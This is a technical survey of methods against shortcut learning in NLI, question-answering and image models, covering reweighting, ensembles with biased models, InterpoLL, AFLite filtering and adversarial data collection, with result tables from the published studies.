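Liu and colleagues divided four datasets into groups by label and shortcut feature, then measured average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group. In Waterbirds, the shortcut is to classify a bird by whether the background is land or water. In CelebA, it is to use gender to predict whether someone is blond. In MNLI, it is to answer "contradiction" when the hypothesis has a negation, and in CivilComments, it is to call a comment toxic when it mentions a demographic group.

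| Dataset | Ordinary training: average / worst group | Just Train Twice: average / worst group | Worst group's share of *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 72.6% | 93.3% / 86.7% | 19.1% |
| CelebA | 95.6% / 47.2% | 88.0% / 81.1% | 9.4% |
| MNLI | 82.4% / 67.9% | 78.6% / 72.6% | 2.2% |
| CivilComments | 92.6% / 57.4% | 91.1% / 69.3% | 7.8% |

The worst group improved on all four datasets, while average accuracy fell. The last column is evidence against the claim that a reference model's errors are mostly conflicting examples. The worst MNLI group, neutral pairs with a negation in the hypothesis, made up only 2.2% of the errors, although this was twice its share of the training data.

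On Waterbirds, *E* also contained many waterbirds photographed on water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first model missed them because waterbirds of any kind were rare in the training data. Leaving these examples out of *E* lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every example in *E* with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86%, so the mix of groups mattered much more than which examples the first model had missed.

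Keeping *E* fixed also helped. When Liu and colleagues updated it every 10 passes through the Waterbirds data, using the second model's current errors, worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they updated it every 50 passes. Focal loss changes its weights even more often, at every training step.

### Learning what a biased model misses

Another approach combines the main model during training with a biased model that has already learned the shortcut and no longer changes. The main model learns to correct the biased model's mistakes and is then used alone. For the biased model, He and colleagues used the same limited classifiers they had used as filters. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) showed that a small general-purpose model can also serve this role, so nobody has to identify the shortcut first.

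Each model gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, which is then converted into a probability. The combined system adds the two models' logits. With two possible answers, let *w* be the biased model's logit for the correct one and *m* the main model's. The combined probability of the correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*m* + *w*)</sup>),

and the loss is −log *P*. The gradient, which determines how strongly an example changes the main model, is the derivative of the loss with respect to *m*. It equals *P* − 1. If the biased model is already sure of the correct answer, *P* is close to 1 and the gradient is close to zero, even if the main model has learned nothing about the example.

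| Biased model's probability for the correct answer | *w* | Size of gradient when *m* = 0 | Size of gradient when *m* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 2% | −4 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

When *m* = 0, an example the biased model gets confidently wrong affects the main model about 55 times as much as one it gets confidently right. The last column shows a drawback. At *m* = −2, the main model gives the correct answer a probability of 12%. Combining it with a biased model that is confidently right raises the probability to 88%, so training does little to correct the main model's error.

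Sanh and colleagues used a 4-million-parameter BERT as the biased model and the standard 110-million-parameter BERT as the main one. They trained both on MNLI. Of the small model's 1,000 most confident errors, 43% were wrong "contradiction" answers to hypotheses with a negation, and another 43% were wrong "entailment" answers to pairs with high word overlap. It had therefore found two known shortcuts without being told about them. The average accuracies over six runs were:

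| Model | MNLI | Hard MNLI pairs | HANS, entailment half | HANS, non-entailment half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small biased model | 66.9% | 46.7% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| BERT, ordinary loss | 84.5% | 77.0% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| BERT, combined loss | 81.4% | 76.5% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| BERT, combined loss plus some ordinary loss | 83.3% | 77.6% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

The combined loss more than doubled accuracy on conflicting HANS pairs but lowered it by 17 points on agreeing pairs and 3 points on MNLI. Adding some ordinary loss reversed most of these drops but also removed about half of the improvement on conflicting pairs.

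The trade-off was much worse with a larger biased model of 41 million parameters. The main model then got 97% of the conflicting HANS pairs right but only 3% of the agreeing ones, and its 28% on MNLI was below chance for three labels. The larger biased model answered so many MNLI pairs correctly that the main model got little training signal from them.

### Blending examples instead of weighting them

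InterpoLL, a 2025 method, avoids much of this loss on ordinary inputs. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, first use a small model's errors to divide the training set into easy and hard examples. Whenever an easy example *x* comes up in training, they pick a random hard example *x*′ with the same label and blend the two:

*z* = (1 − λ) *f*(*x*) + λ *f*(*x*′)

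Here *f*(*x*) is the list of numbers that represents the example just before the model's final classification step, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. If one of these numbers tracks word overlap and is 1 for the easy example and 0 for the hard one, λ = 0.3 reduces the easy example's value to 0.7. The easy example keeps its full weight but has a weaker shortcut feature, and hard examples are unchanged.

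Korakakis and colleagues compared InterpoLL with the earlier methods on BERT, averaging five runs:

| Method | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9% | 62.4% |
| Ensemble with a model of a known bias | 83.8% | 69.7% |
| Ensemble with a small general-purpose model (Sanh and colleagues) | 83.8% | 71.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 84.1% | 71.8% |
| InterpoLL | 84.6% | 75.6% |

InterpoLL also raised the HANS score of T5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 78.9% to 84.5%. InterpoLL was far less sensitive than the ensemble to the choice of reference model. When BERT-large, which is bigger than the main model, was used to pick out the hard examples, the HANS score fell only to 74.8% and MNLI accuracy barely changed.

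They also measured how easily a separate classifier could detect word overlap from each model's internal representations. Overlap was easier to detect after Just Train Twice or ensemble training than after ordinary training, even though those models relied on it less in their answers. It was about as easy to detect after InterpoLL as after ordinary training. The earlier methods may therefore have changed how the models used the shortcut feature without removing it.

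### Why the weights can stop mattering

When a model is too small to fit every training example, the example weights determine which ones it gets wrong. A large network can often fit them all, which may leave no training errors to trade off.

Take a linear model that predicts +1 or −1 by adding up one coefficient for each feature an example has. Three training examples share a shortcut feature, and each also has a private feature found in no other example. Two are agreeing examples with the label +1, and the third is a conflicting example with the label −1. If all coefficients start at zero, training on squared error until the model fits all three examples gives these results:

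| Training examples | Weight of the conflicting example | Final shortcut coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Two agreeing, one conflicting | 1 | 0.25 |
| Two agreeing, one conflicting | 100 | 0.25 |
| One agreeing, one conflicting | any above zero | 0 |
| One conflicting | any above zero | −0.5 |

In the first two cases, the model fits the conflicting example by giving that example's private feature a coefficient of −1.25 (0.25 − 1.25 = −1), so it memorises the exception and keeps the shortcut. A weight of 100 makes this happen sooner but doesn't change the final coefficients, whereas deleting agreeing examples does.

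Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove the general result. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) For a linear model with squared error, each training step changes the coefficients θ as follows:

θ ← θ − η Σ *q*<sub>*i*</sub> (*f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) − *y*<sub>*i*</sub>) *x*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here η is the step size, and *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight of example *i*, which has input *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, label *y*<sub>*i*</sub> and prediction *f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>). Every step is a linear combination of the training inputs, whatever the example weights are. If no input is a linear combination of the others, only one setting of the model's parameters reachable by such steps fits all the labels, and training ends there.

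The proof assumes small steps, training that continues until the model fits every example, and weights that settle at values above zero. It therefore covers weights that change during training but not deletion, which sets a weight to exactly zero. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to extremely wide, fully connected neural networks trained with squared error. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) had already shown that, whatever the fixed weights, a linear classifier's final boundary between classes is the one that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training examples.

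The ensemble loss has a similar limit in the linear case. Once the combined system fits an example well, the gradient's size is approximately e<sup>−*w*</sup> × e<sup>−*m*</sup>. Since *w* is fixed, the biased model now contributes only a constant weight, e<sup>−*w*</sup>.

Experiments on practical networks found a similar pattern. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of images classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to that share. Removing images of one class did shift predictions towards the other, and giving the smaller class more weight did not correct this.

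Early stopping preserves some of the effect of the weights. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the training data to lose their influence, and fine-tuning BERT usually takes three or four. The limit may therefore not apply to ordinary fine-tuning, and the improvements on HANS don't contradict it.

L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values, also restored some of the effect of weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Zhai and colleagues show that the penalty works only if it makes the model fit its training data noticeably worse. In their wide networks, if the training loss still falls below a small value ε, the outputs differ from those of the unweighted, unpenalised model by at most an amount on the order of √ε.

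Someone therefore has to choose how long to train and how strong a penalty to use, and average accuracy is a poor guide. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings for Just Train Twice by average accuracy, they typically got weaker penalties and longer training. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, below what ordinary training achieved when its settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy. Choosing by worst-group accuracy required only 119 validation images labelled by group, but the researchers had to know the shortcut to define the groups.

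## Tests on which filtered training helped

Weights on training examples can lose their influence once a large model fits all its training data, but deleting examples still changes what the model learns. The best evidence that deletion can help comes from Le Bras and colleagues, who trained RoBERTa-large on three versions of SNLI and tested it on data from other sources.

The researchers trained on three versions of SNLI: the full dataset of 550,000 pairs, the 182,000 pairs that AFLite kept, and a random sample of 182,000 pairs. The random sample was a control to show how much of any change came from having less data. The filtered set was about twice as large as the 92,000-pair set they used to measure how hard SNLI becomes after filtering. They filtered less strictly here because seeing more of the task helps somewhat on out-of-distribution tests.

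### Large gains on conflicting HANS pairs

Filtering helped most on HANS. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on the non-entailment half, averaged over five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Version of the overlap shortcut | Full SNLI | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words in any order | 88.4% ± 2.2 | 56.6% ± 14.7 | 94.1% ± 3.5 |
| Unbroken stretch of the premise | 28.2% ± 3.4 | 19.6% ± 5.6 | 46.3% ± 6.0 |
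| Complete grammatical unit | 21.7% ± 7.1 | 13.8% ± 2.9 | 38.5% ± 15.2 |
| Average of the three | 46.1% | 30.0% | 59.6% |

In the second type, the premise might be "The doctor near the actor danced" and the hypothesis "The actor danced". In the third type, the premise might be "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The artist slept".

The filtered set beat the random one by 25 to 38 points, so the pairs AFLite kept were far more useful for this test than typical SNLI pairs. It also beat the full dataset by 6 to 18 points, which is more surprising because the full dataset contains every pair in the filtered set. RoBERTa therefore did better because the other pairs were left out.

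Some of these averages are uncertain. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) had reported that models with similar test scores can generalise very differently, so Le Bras and colleagues trained each model five times. The 18-point gain on unbroken stretches is three times the larger standard deviation, but the 17-point gain on grammatical units is barely more than one standard deviation. Even after filtering, RoBERTa got most pairs of both types wrong.

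### Mixed results on other language tests

Le Bras and colleagues also used NLI Diagnostics, a handwritten set that tests separate language skills, and a group of stress tests. The stress tests check whether a model can handle difficult meanings, irrelevant material and typing errors.

| Test | Full SNLI | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostics: world knowledge and common sense | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
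| Diagnostics: logic | 57.8% | 53.9% | 58.7% |
| Diagnostics: who did what to whom | 72.6% | 71.2% | 69.9% |
| Diagnostics: word meaning | 65.7% | 65.6% | 66.5% |
| Stress: difficult meanings | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| Stress: irrelevant material | 73.5% | 73.0% | 72.0% |
| Stress: typing errors | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

Training on the filtered set gave the best score on three tests, the full dataset on three and the random subset on one. The filtered and full models differed by about a point on most tests, so filtering roughly preserved performance with a third of the data. Le Bras and colleagues say that the filtered model matched or exceeded the full one on all these tests, within the standard deviation. That isn't true of the "who did what to whom" test, where the filtered model was 2.7 points behind and the standard deviations were 0.9 and 1.3.

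That exception matters for interpreting HANS because many HANS pairs depend on who did what to whom, such as those about the judge and the actor. If filtering had made RoBERTa better at tracking these roles in general, its score on the diagnostic should have risen too.

Training on the filtered set also gave better results on Adversarial NLI, for which people wrote hypotheses meant to make a model fail, in three rounds of increasing difficulty. For this test, Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa first on SNLI and then on each round's training data.

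| SNLI data used first | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 58.5% | 48.3% | 50.1% |
| Filtered | 65.1% | 49.1% | 52.8% |

Filtered SNLI was a better starting point in every round, though by less than a point in round 2. These runs weren't repeated and didn't include a random subset, so it's unclear how much of the smaller gains is due to chance. Because the models had extra training, the scores also don't show how well a model trained only on filtered SNLI handles these pairs.

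### A smaller benefit for images

Le Bras and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used AFLite to select 40% of the training images, then compared EfficientNet classifiers trained on that subset, on a random 40% and on the full set. They tested the classifiers on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because an earlier classifier had misclassified them.

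| Training images | EfficientNet-B5 | EfficientNet-B7 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ImageNet | 16.5% | 20.6% |
| Random 40% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Filtered 40% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

Filtering was better than random selection but much worse than using all the data. For the larger model, B7, random selection lowered performance by 12.1 points, and filtering recovered only 1.9 of them.

Le Bras and colleagues attribute the difference between the ImageNet and SNLI results partly to pretraining. RoBERTa had learned much about language from other text before it was trained on NLI data, while EfficientNet had to learn visual features from ImageNet alone. Removing 60% of the training data can do more harm to a model that has to learn basic features from it. ImageNet also has many classes with uneven numbers of images, which makes it harder to find a small subset that generalises well.

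### The missing half of HANS

All the HANS scores for filtered training come from the non-entailment half, where the overlap shortcut is always wrong. A model that answered "not entailment" to every pair would score 100% on this half and 0% on the other. It is therefore unclear from the published scores whether RoBERTa learned the intended rule or became less likely to answer "entailment" when two sentences share many words.

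AFLite changed SNLI in ways that could cause such reluctance. Le Bras and colleagues note that the pairs it removed had more word overlap than those it kept, and some were simple entailments such as "A man smiles". They also found that the filtered set had many more neutral pairs than contradictions. HANS counts "neutral" as non-entailment, so a model that answers "neutral" whenever it's unsure will do well on this half.

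McCoy and colleagues saw an extreme version of this problem when they added HANS-like pairs to BERT's training data but held back some types for testing. When they held back entailed passive sentences, BERT got 0% of them right. The training data still contained many passive sentences that didn't entail their hypotheses, and BERT may have learned that a passive premise always means "not entailment". A test with only non-entailed passives would have missed this failure.

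In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021), RoBERTa-large had a median accuracy of at least 90% on the entailment half of HANS after every round of data collection, and close to 100% when its training also included MNLI. The model trained on full SNLI probably scored high there too. Filtering raised average accuracy on the non-entailment half by 13.5 points, so the filtered model would have been worse on HANS overall if its accuracy on the entailment half fell by more than that. A fall of that size is plausible, because BERT lost 17 points on the entailment half when Sanh and colleagues trained it to correct a biased model's mistakes.

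### What a full test would report

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, ask whether methods like these teach models to understand language better or only bias them in another direction. They propose that an improved model should still answer correctly the unambiguous examples the original model got right, even those that contain the shortcut. For filtering, that means measuring accuracy on both agreeing and conflicting examples.

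Their own method keeps every training example but trains the model to be less confident on those a biased model can solve. An ordinary model first assigns probabilities to the three labels. If the biased model gives the correct label a probability of β, they raise each of the ordinary model's probabilities to the power 1 − β, rescale them to sum to one, and train a new model to match the results. With β = 0.8, probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% become about 47%, 26% and 26%. The correct label is still the most likely, so the new model can learn from the example.

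With this method, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, and its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.3%. The HANS figures cover both halves, so a model couldn't raise them just by answering "not entailment" more often. Separate scores for the two halves would be more informative, since an average can hide a loss on one of them.

A full test of AFLite would compare the full, random and filtered training sets on:

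- both halves of HANS, scored separately;
- the original SNLI test pairs, without filtering;
- ordinary sentence pairs from another source, such as MNLI;
- easy, intermediate and hard test pairs, scored separately.

The original experiments don't fill these gaps, because Le Bras and colleagues tested the filtered models on filtered SNLI and ImageNet data. Accuracy on ordinary inputs could fall a long way, as it did on SNLI with the cruder filters that He and colleagues used.

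*How Hard is this Test Set?* (Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for automatically dividing NLI test sets into three levels of difficulty. The levels are based on how a model's predictions develop during training, so nobody has to write artificial test sentences.

### Lower human accuracy on filtered data

People also did worse on the filtered data. Le Bras and colleagues estimated human accuracy, the share of human answers that match the official label, from the five labels annotators had given each SNLI evaluation pair. It was 88.1% on the original data and 77.8% on the strictest filtered version, which had 92,000 training pairs. They didn't report human accuracy for the larger filtered set used in the HANS experiment.

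They acknowledge that AFLite may remove genuinely easy examples along with those that contain shortcuts, and suggest that future filters take human accuracy into account.

RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 30 points, three times as much as human accuracy. This fits the idea that AFLite mostly removes shortcuts, which help models more than people. But AFLite used RoBERTa's features to choose the pairs, so we would expect a larger drop for RoBERTa anyway.

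Models that see only the hypothesis give a more direct sign that AFLite removed shortcuts. RoBERTa scored 72.0% in this setting on full SNLI, 70.4% on a random subset of 92,000 pairs and 48.5% on the filtered pairs. AFLite had removed many of the clues in the hypotheses, though some may have remained. Random guessing would score 33%, but the labels in the filtered set are uneven, so a model could beat that without using any clue.

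Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that removing every such clue is neither possible nor desirable. Balancing individual words isn't enough, because more powerful models keep finding smaller correlations. A dataset with no correlations left might also lack the regularities that reflect common sense and world knowledge, which a model needs to learn.

### A partial test with newer models

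RoBERTa and EfficientNet were strong models in 2020 but are now far behind. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) compared RoBERTa-large, trained on all of SNLI, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, trained on only 10,000 SNLI pairs. On the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, without training on that dataset, RoBERTa scored 43%, 29% and 28%, and GPT-4o-mini scored 66%, 58% and 55%.

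They then tested whether harder training examples would help GPT-4o-mini. They replaced at most 15% of the 10,000 training pairs and kept the size of the training set fixed, so this wasn't a replication of AFLite. They chose the replacements from another 10,000 pairs in several ways, such as taking those that the already trained model got wrong or was most uncertain about. The table shows averages over five runs. The harder tests are those on which the original model scored below 70%, and the rest are the easier ones.

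| Replacement pairs | Labels judged wrong | SNLI | Harder tests | Easier tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% (original data) | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Random | – | 92.6% | 59.5% | 79.2% |
| Model got them wrong | 54% | 92.3% | 59.4% | 78.6% |
| Model was most uncertain | 24% | 92.8% | 61.1% | 80.3% |

Pairs that the model got wrong didn't help on the harder tests, and accuracy on the easier ones was a point lower than with no replacements. Bad labels are a likely reason, because a filter that keeps the pairs a model gets wrong will also keep many of the dataset's mislabeled pairs. One of the researchers checked 50 of the selected pairs and disagreed with the label on 54% of them, although NLI labels can be a matter of opinion.

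Uncertain pairs worked better, raising accuracy on the harder tests from 59.6% to 60.5% over 20 runs, a statistically significant gain. They changed accuracy on the easier tests by only 0.1 points. Replacing more than 15% of the data with them slightly lowered accuracy on SNLI and the harder tests.

Stacey and colleagues also tried making room for the uncertain pairs by removing the pairs the model was most confident about, instead of random ones. This is closer to what AFLite does, and it changed the average scores by less than half a point. The benefit in this experiment therefore came from adding uncertain pairs, with little or none from deleting easy ones. AFLite deletes a much larger share of the data, so its effect could be different.

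Skipping SNLI training worked better than any of these training sets. Without that training, and with three worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 64.8% on the harder tests and 83.0% on the easier ones.

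## Worse results on ordinary questions: the randomised study

The AFLite experiments didn't measure accuracy on ordinary data from other sources. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) measured it for *adversarial data collection*, a related way of getting hard examples. People write new examples that they hope a given model will answer wrongly. Training only on the successful attempts is a form of hard-example filtering, with the attacked model as the reference model.

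*Dynabench* (2021) presents an online platform for this kind of collection. The paper describes the hope behind it as a "virtuous cycle" in which examples that defeat the current model help train a stronger one, and people then look for the stronger model's mistakes.

### How the study worked

The task was to read a short passage and mark the words in it that answer a question. Kaushik and colleagues took the first 100 words of 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They trained BERT and ELECTRA, another language model of similar size, on 23,100 existing questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches. Then they randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to write one of three kinds of question:

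- questions that BERT would get wrong;
- questions that ELECTRA would get wrong;
- ordinary questions, with no model involved.

All three groups worked from the same passages and earned $0.75 for writing five questions about each. Workers in the first two groups earned another $0.15 for every question that fooled the model, so they could double their pay. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions. Because workers were assigned to groups at random, differences between the three kinds of question come from the task and the bonus, not from who wrote them.

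Kaushik and colleagues matched the training sets passage by passage. If three of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, those three went into the first set. A random three of the same five went into a second set, and a random three of the ordinary questions about that passage went into a third. Each set had about 11,300 questions, and the corresponding sets for ELECTRA had about 14,600 each. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set. The scores below are average exact-match scores, the percentage of answers that match the official one word for word.

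### Better on adversarial tests, worse on most others

The adversarial tests came from an earlier project, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, for which crowdworkers wrote questions to fool RoBERTa, BERT or an older model called BiDAF. RoBERTa did better on all three tests after training on questions aimed at BERT than after training on ordinary ones:

| Test questions aimed at | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random sample of attempts to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
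|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| BiDAF | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |

The 9.1-point gain in the first row shows that some of what RoBERTa learned from the questions carried over to questions that other people wrote against a different model.

Kaushik and colleagues also tested the models on 12 outside datasets, most of which nobody had written to defeat a model. Here ordinary questions were usually the better training data. BERT did significantly better with them than with the fooling questions on 9 of the 12 datasets, and by more than 10 points on 6 of those. Some of the results for BERT and RoBERTa were:

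| Test | BERT: fooling | BERT: random attempts | BERT: ordinary | RoBERTa: fooling | RoBERTa: random attempts | RoBERTa: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 42.6 | 51.9 | 56.4 | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA (news) | 22.7 | 29.6 | 32.0 | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 16.1 | 24.7 | 28.6 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 23.5 | 30.3 | 35.1 | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
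| DROP (arithmetic, comparison) | 11.5 | 14.4 | 14.6 | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |

The main exception is DROP, which was itself collected adversarially against BiDAF. RoBERTa scored about 10 points higher on DROP after training on fooling questions than after training on ordinary ones, though BERT gained nothing from adversarial data. But RoBERTa also scored 34.7 on DROP after training on 11,300 of the original Natural Questions, which nobody had written to fool a model. Much of RoBERTa's gap therefore comes from a weakness in the newly written ordinary questions.

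### The effect of keeping only the successes

The same workers wrote the questions in the first two training sets, with the same incentive and about the same passages. The sets differ only in whether the researchers kept the questions that fooled BERT or a random sample of all the attempts, so comparing them isolates the effect of filtering.

On SQuAD, BERT scored 13.8 points lower after training on fooling questions than after training on ordinary ones. Filtering accounts for 9.3 of those points, and the workers' attempts to fool the model account for the other 4.5. RoBERTa scored 6.4 points lower, and filtering accounts for 5.4 of those points. Each of the three models did worse on all 12 outside datasets when trained on the fooling questions than when trained on the random sample. BERT's results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points on SQuAD after training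 on fooling questions. RoBERTa's standard deviations on SQuAD were 0.6 points or less, so its smaller differences are better evidence.

The two sets also overlap heavily. On average, at least 3.3 of the five questions per training passage fooled BERT, so roughly two thirds or more of the random sample should have fooled it too. Replacing the remaining third or less with questions that did fool BERT was enough to cause the drop.

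Filtering brought almost no benefit on the adversarial tests, where RoBERTa did about as well when trained on the random sample as when trained on the questions that had fooled a model. Kaushik and colleagues concluded that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. If so, researchers who collect adversarial data should also keep the questions that don't fool the model.

The effect of filtering was smaller when ELECTRA was the model that question writers tried to fool. RoBERTa scored 66.2 on SQuAD when trained on the questions that fooled ELECTRA, 66.9 when trained on a random sample of attempts, and 68.4 when trained on ordinary questions. ELECTRA itself did about equally well on SQuAD when trained on any of the three sets.

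### Bad questions and missing questions

One possible cause is label noise, since a filter tends to keep mislabelled examples. The bonus may have made this worse, because a question with a wrong or unclear answer would usually count as fooling the model. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about 20% of the questions, although they discarded all work by anyone who failed at least a fifth of those checks. One question that fooled BERT asks two things at once, what the ancient city of Lothal is and where it was.

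Bartolo and colleagues estimated how common such questions are. They asked three people to answer each test and validation question, and counted it as answerable if at least one gave the official answer. By this measure, 88% of the questions that fooled BiDAF were answerable, as were 85% of those that fooled BERT and 83% of those that fooled RoBERTa. They note that some of the rest may be valid but difficult. Label noise can't fully explain the worse results, since training on the fooling questions made RoBERTa much better on other adversarial tests.

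The other possible cause is a shift in what people asked about. Kaushik and colleagues counted the opening words of the 1,130 questions in each validation set:

| First word | Fooled BERT | Random attempts to fool BERT | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 587 | 492 | 416 |
| Who | 159 | 182 | 220 |
| When | 50 | 103 | 148 |

"Who" and "when" questions make up 33% of the ordinary set, 25% of the random attempts and 18% of the fooling questions. BERT was probably good at finding names and dates, so workers learned to ask about other things, and filtering then removed many of the name and date questions they did write. A model trained on what remains gets less practice with some of the most common kinds of question. The shift may also have helped on DROP, because more of the questions required numerical reasoning. In samples of 100 questions, 11 of the fooling questions and 18 of the random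 attempts did, compared with 7 of the ordinary questions.

The study doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Measuring this would take further training runs, for example with the mix of question types held constant or with every label checked. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers existing questions to edit, which might limit the shift in topics.

### Stronger opponents and less ordinary questions

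In *Beat the AI*, the damage to ordinary questions grew with the strength of the model that people were trying to fool. Bartolo and colleagues collected 10,000 training questions against each of three models and kept only those the model got wrong. For comparison, they took 10,000 original SQuAD questions about the same passages. RoBERTa's exact-match scores were:

| Training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | DROP |
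|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 68.6 | 43.9 | 25.0 |
| Fooled BiDAF | 64.8 | 48.4 | 44.5 |
| Fooled BERT | 59.5 | 45.8 | 42.2 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 56.2 | 43.6 | 41.2 |

Training on questions written to defeat a weak model lowered SQuAD scores only slightly and may have raised Natural Questions scores, while training on questions written to defeat a strong model reduced SQuAD scores by 12 points. These comparisons weren't randomised, because different workers had written the SQuAD questions years earlier. But they show the same trade-off, with lower accuracy on ordinary questions and higher accuracy on adversarial ones.

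Bartolo and colleagues compared 100 questions from each dataset. In SQuAD, the passage stated the answer to 57% of the questions almost word for word. The same was true of 42% of Natural Questions, but only 8% of the questions that fooled BiDAF. Questions that fooled stronger models needed more outside knowledge and more steps of reasoning. Selecting questions that fooled even a weak model like BiDAF had therefore removed most of the simplest ones, and using stronger models moved the rest further from what people ordinarily ask.

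Some of the questions were hard only for one copy of a model. When the researchers retrained BERT on the same data with a different random seed, it correctly answered 19% of the test questions that had fooled the first copy. They suggest having question writers try to fool several models together instead of one.

### What mixing in ordinary data repairs

One remedy is to add ordinary data to the hard examples, and this worked well in *Beat the AI*. RoBERTa scored 73.2 on SQuAD after training on the full set of about 87,600 SQuAD questions, and 73.5 after the researchers added the 10,000 questions that had fooled RoBERTa. Its score on new adversarial questions of the same kind rose from 16.1 to 34.7. The researchers think that models trained only on the adversarial questions may overfit to them, and that adding ordinary questions reduces this.

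Kaushik and colleagues found a more limited repair. They combined their new questions with all 23,100 of the original ones and trained RoBERTa on the result:

| Test | Original questions only | Original + fooling | Original + ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out original questions | 73.5 | 72.6 | 73.0 |
| Questions aimed at RoBERTa | 15.7 | 25.2 | 16.1 |
| SQuAD | 61.9 | 58.2 | 66.6 |
| NewsQA | 38.6 | 33.9 | 44.2 |
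| TriviaQA | 47.5 | 38.8 | 48.0 |
| DROP | 37.2 | 43.3 | 40.2 |

Training on fooling questions alone had given RoBERTa a score of only 41.4 on the held-out original questions, so mixing in the original questions recovered almost all of the in-distribution loss. But on 10 of the 12 out-of-distribution datasets, RoBERTa still did worse with the mixture than with the original questions alone. Adding the same number of ordinary questions instead improved its score on 8 of the 12.

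BERT started with a much lower score and improved more with the extra data. Adding fooling questions raised its SQuAD score from 32.5 to 47.6, but adding ordinary ones raised it to 57.0.

Bartolo and colleagues reported results for mixed training sets on SQuAD and their own adversarial tests, where mixing looks harmless. The losses in the randomised study appear only on datasets from other sources, so a safety check that used only the first kind of test could miss them.

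Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, found that training on adversarial data made a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it was right, especially on ambiguous inputs. Mixing in ordinary data reduced the problem.

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) reports a more favourable result. The researchers used a small set of human-written adversarial questions to generate a much larger synthetic set, then filtered or relabelled the new questions to improve quality. Adding these questions to the training data improved results on 9 of the same 12 outside datasets and reduced how often crowdworkers fooled the model from 17.6% to 8.8%. Adversarial examples can therefore help on outside data when there are enough of them and their quality is controlled. But the researchers only added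 data, so they didn't test what happens when ordinary examples are removed.

### Filtering compared with other remedies

In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared filtering with three other ways of improving out-of-distribution accuracy: adding other datasets, augmenting the training data with altered copies of its examples, and debiasing, which changes how the model trains. They tested all four on NLI, question answering and handwritten digit recognition. The filter was AFLite, which they adapted for question answering, and it kept 10% of the data.

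For question answering, they trained models that saw the passage but not the question, and kept the questions whose answers those models were worst at guessing. The average scores on outside tests were:

| Method | NLI | Question answering | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 61.7 | 32.9 | 46.0 |
| Added datasets | 63.3 | 42.7 | 47.4 |
| Augmentation | 63.1 | 32.4 | 53.2 |
| Debiasing | 63.4 | 34.3 | 68.7 |
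| Filtering | 65.8 | 21.4 | 33.7 |

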